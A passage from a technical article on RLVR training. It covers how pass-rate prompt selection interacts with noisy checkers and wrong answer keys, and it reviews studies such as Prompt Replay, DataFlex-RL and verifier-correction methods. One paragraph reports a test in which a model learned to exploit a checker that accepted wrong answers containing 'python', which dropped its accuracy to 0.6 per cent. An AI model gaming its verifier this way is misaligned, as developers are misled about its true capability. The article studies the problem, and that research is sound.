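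The problem arises when old attempts determine which prompts the model attempts next. Dynamic sampling, a technique used in the RLVR algorithm DAPO, avoids it by generating the attempts first and discarding groups with uniform rewards. The remaining groups all have mixed rewards, but generating the discarded ones still uses computing time.

### A random checker keeps the top score

More attempts do not help if the checker itself produces the variation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, distinguish false positives (wrong answers accepted) from false negatives (right answers rejected). Let FP and FN be their rates. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the measured pass rate q is related to the true rate p by

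q = FP + J · p, where J = 1 − FP − FN

The variance of the reward then splits much as the squared TD-error does:

q(1 − q) = J² · p(1 − p) + p · FN(1 − FN) + (1 − p) · FP(1 − FP)

Only the first term reflects differences between right and wrong answers. The other two are noise from the checker, and training cannot remove it.

| Checker | True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Score q(1 − q) | Part due to checker noise |
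|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FP 0.1, FN 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| FP 0.1, FN 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin flip | Any | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A prompt whose checker accepts half of all answers at random therefore keeps the top score. Its advantages are unrelated to correctness, so each update from that prompt pushes the model in a random direction.

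The share of such prompts among those selected can also grow as training succeeds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts have a random checker, 200 have a true pass rate of 0.5, and 790 have a true pass rate of 0.95. If we keep the prompts with three to five successes in eight attempts, about 5 per cent of those kept have a random checker. Once training has raised the 200 learnable prompts to 0.95 as well, that share is 55 per cent. Noise takes over the selection in the same way as in the replay buffer with coin-flip rewards. Both examples are calculations, not experimental results.

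It is unclear how often real checkers behave like this. Many are deterministic, and their errors depend on the answer. A checker that accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5" will produce mixed groups for a model that answers correctly but varies its notation. But the model can learn the accepted notation, which raises the pass rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of rewrites equivalent to the reference answer. A sampled verdict from another language model, or a program test that depends on timing, would be closer to a coin flip.

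### Replaying prompts instead of answers

Baroian and Berger's method, Prompt Replay, adapts PER to RLVR but stores only the prompts. The model writes new answers each time it reuses a prompt, so it never trains on attempts by an older version of itself.

1. The model attempts each of 32 prompts 16 times.
2. Prompts with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 enter a buffer, where they must wait at least 10 training steps before reuse.
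3. The program fills up to three-quarters of the next batch from the buffer, starting with the prompts whose stored pass rates are closest to 0.5. The rest come from the full dataset.
4. After each reuse, the program recalculates the pass rate from the new attempts and keeps the prompt only if it is still in range. After 15 reuses the prompt leaves the buffer, although ordinary sampling can still pick it.

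Recalculating the pass rate accounts for the effect of training, so a prompt drops out if practice raises its pass rate above 0.75. Recalculating also corrects for luck in the attempts. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.9 has about a 7 per cent chance of entering the buffer, and the same chance of staying after its first reuse. Rescoring a stored transition in ordinary replay lacks this benefit.

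By contrast, a prompt with a coin-flip checker passes each of these tests 98 per cent of the time. Once in the buffer, it has about a 74 per cent chance of remaining eligible for all 15 reuses, so the limit on reuse restricts it more than the recalculated score does.

Stored pass rates still go out of date during the waiting period. *DARE* (2026) addresses this kind of staleness by reweighting stored attempts to account for differences between the current model and the earlier models that generated them. Even an up-to-date pass rate does not measure how much value a prompt has lost through repetition.

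Baroian and Berger trained Llama-3.2-3B on one set of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on two. Prompt Replay reduced the number of prompts that the model always failed, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose faster at first. Accuracy then levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary training continued for longer and levelled off about 2 percentage points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings caused overfitting by reusing a few prompts too often.

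The early gains came partly from saved computing time. With Prompt Replay, Llama completed 150 steps in the time ordinary training took to complete 50. In one of the Qwen comparisons, extra hardware removed the bottleneck in generating attempts, and Prompt Replay completed hardly any more steps than the baseline. Each comparison used one training run, and none separated the benefit of avoiding impossible prompts from that of ranking the others by how close their pass rates were to 0.5.

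Baroian and Berger's test of different waiting periods was uninformative because the model they used, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did at least as well when it trained on the same 32 prompts at every step as when it used all 13,000. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so they discarded the test and warn against relying on these models alone.

### Wrong answer keys

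Unlike a random checker, a wrong answer key is wrong in the same way every time. Its effect depends on whether the model ever gives the answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if it sometimes does. An inactive label makes the pass rate zero and wastes the attempts, whereas an active label causes training to reward the error.

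Selecting prompts by pass rate removes inactive wrong labels, but active ones can look ideal. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question half the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the measured pass rate is 0.4 and the score is 0.24, almost the maximum. Training then makes the wrong answer more common until the pass rate approaches 1. The prompt then falls outside the selected range, just as it would if the model had learned the right answer.

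Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share of wrong labels. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Even with 90 per cent inactive labels, the model learned a good deal from the remaining 80 problems, but training with 90 per cent active labels left it worse than before.

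Yang and colleagues also tested small-loss selection, a standard defence in image classification that treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled. With half the labels wrong and active, it reduced accuracy from 35.5 to 18.1 per cent, while random selection gave 34.8. They explain that in RLVR a small loss often means all attempts received the same reward, which is not evidence that the label is correct.

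### Does dynamic sampling protect against bad labels?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier claims that RLVR tolerates very poor labels. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on entirely incorrect answers scored within 5 per cent of models trained on correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Their "incorrect" labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected.

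Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. They used language models to find alternative answers and compare them with the labels, then checked samples by hand. In all, they removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset. In a final sample of 100 labels, they found no remaining errors by the language-model judge.

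With the cleaned set of wrong labels, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 per cent lower than with correct labels, and the drops on other benchmarks were similar. Rewarding any answer in the required format worked about as well as using the wrong labels. The model earned 149 per cent more reward on average from the wrong labels than from correct ones, because the wrong labels were errors it already tended to make. Many of them were active in Yang and colleagues' terms.

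Zhu and Kang then mixed correct and wrong labels in equal parts and tested five modified algorithms, two of which, DAPO and TIS, include dynamic sampling. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 per cent across all benchmarks at once, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 per cent below GRPO trained on clean data. This is consistent with dynamic sampling removing uniform groups but keeping active wrong labels. However, DAPO and TIS also change other parts of the update, so the test does not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling.

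Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

Zhu and Kang also criticise a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Their model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of deterministic checkers. The objection doesn't make the result wrong, but it limits what the result shows about practice.

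Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by separating random errors from those that the model can learn to trigger. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5 to 30 per cent. It was 0.781 when both rates were 50 per cent, which makes the checker equivalent to a coin flip. Tolerance varies, though, and Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed at a flip rate of 30 per cent.

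A checker error that the model can trigger may be harmful even if it is rare at first. In a controlled arithmetic test, a checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training. The measured pass rate would rise as such a trick spread, so selecting by pass rate would class these prompts as learnable and later as solved. Here training changes the relation between the measured pass rate and real success, which fits the causal Goodhart effect. Chance variation in the model's attempts and the checker's verdicts fits the regressional effect, although none of these studies uses Manheim and Garrabrant's categories.

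### Correcting the checker

If the error rates are known, one can reverse their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each observed reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

The same formula could correct a pass rate. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, a measured rate of 0.8 becomes 1, which correctly identifies the prompt as mastered. But if the developer knows only the average error rates, a prompt with a coin-flip checker gets a corrected rate of 0.57. Using that checker's own error rates makes the denominator zero, because its verdicts contain no information about whether the answers are correct.

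Cai and colleagues also adjust the update itself, using only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 41.1 per cent with the rule-based checker alone and 43.1 per cent with this adjustment. Using a language model as the only checker gave 29.6 per cent. Rechecking with a language model is therefore useful for estimating errors, even though the model is a poor replacement for the rule-based checker.

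Yang and colleagues correct wrong answer keys by replacing a label with the model's most common answer, provided that answer has been gaining support and is also the most common one historically. With half the labels wrong, this raised accuracy from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent for inactive errors and from 35.5 to 41.9 per cent for active errors. The method depends on the model learning enough from correct labels to overcome the effect of the wrong ones. With 90 per cent active errors, accuracy reached only 25.1 per cent, about the same as the untrained model.

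Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot always detect accepted errors from what they observe during training. Their correction relies on additional audits of whether answers are right.

Audits are expensive, so it matters which prompts get them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own majority answers. Its method obtains correct labels for the prompts where a mistake would change the advantages most. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, correcting the label reverses the sign of every advantage. If none of the eight is right, the correction only sets the advantages to zero, a change half as large. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage on prompts where the model is split between a right answer and a wrong one, and selection by pass rate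 favours those same prompts. With correct labels for 20 per cent of the prompts, the method consistently did better than training on majority answers alone.

### Comparisons with random selection

The most careful direct comparison found no clear benefit from choosing data by difficulty. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with uniform sampling and with eight methods for selecting or reweighting attempts, using the same 12 random seeds for each. One method kept only prompts with a pass rate strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, and another weighted attempts in a way inspired by PER. Uniform GRPO raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 7.76 percentage points. The different methods' averages were within 0.97 points of each other, and none was clearly better than uniform sampling.

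However, all eight methods acted after the model had generated its attempts, so they could not save the time spent on prompts that were too easy or too hard. The pass-rate filter could also offer little benefit, because it kept only groups with two or three successes out of five attempts. Of the groups it discarded, those with zero or five successes would have had zero advantages anyway, while those with one or four could have helped train the model. The study is therefore strong evidence against filtering attempts already generated, but weaker evidence against choosing prompts in advance.

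Liang and colleagues tested three methods that chose prompts in advance, but these adjusted only the proportions of mathematics, logic and science prompts, and none clearly beat an equal mixture. The researchers also show that a study with fewer benchmarks could easily make one method look best. For nine training methods on a related model, rankings based on six mostly mathematical benchmarks had a correlation of −0.33 with rankings based on all 12.

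*ExGRPO* (2025) reports a more favourable result for pass rates. It replays earlier questions and answers, and prefers questions with a pass rate near 0.5. This preference consistently beat random selection, which was only slightly better than no replay. Shifting it towards easier or harder questions made results worse. *ExGRPO* reuses old answers as well as questions, so it tests a different use of the pass rate from the filter in *DataFlex-RL*.

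Selecting prompts by their estimated influence on other problems may work better than selecting them by difficulty. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) compares influence-based selection with selecting a random tenth of the data at each phase. After 1,000 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.3 per cent with influence-based selection, 68.0 with random selection and 69.4 with all the data. The 0.9-point gain over using all the data is smaller than the spread between methods that Liang and colleagues could not distinguish from chance on a larger model.
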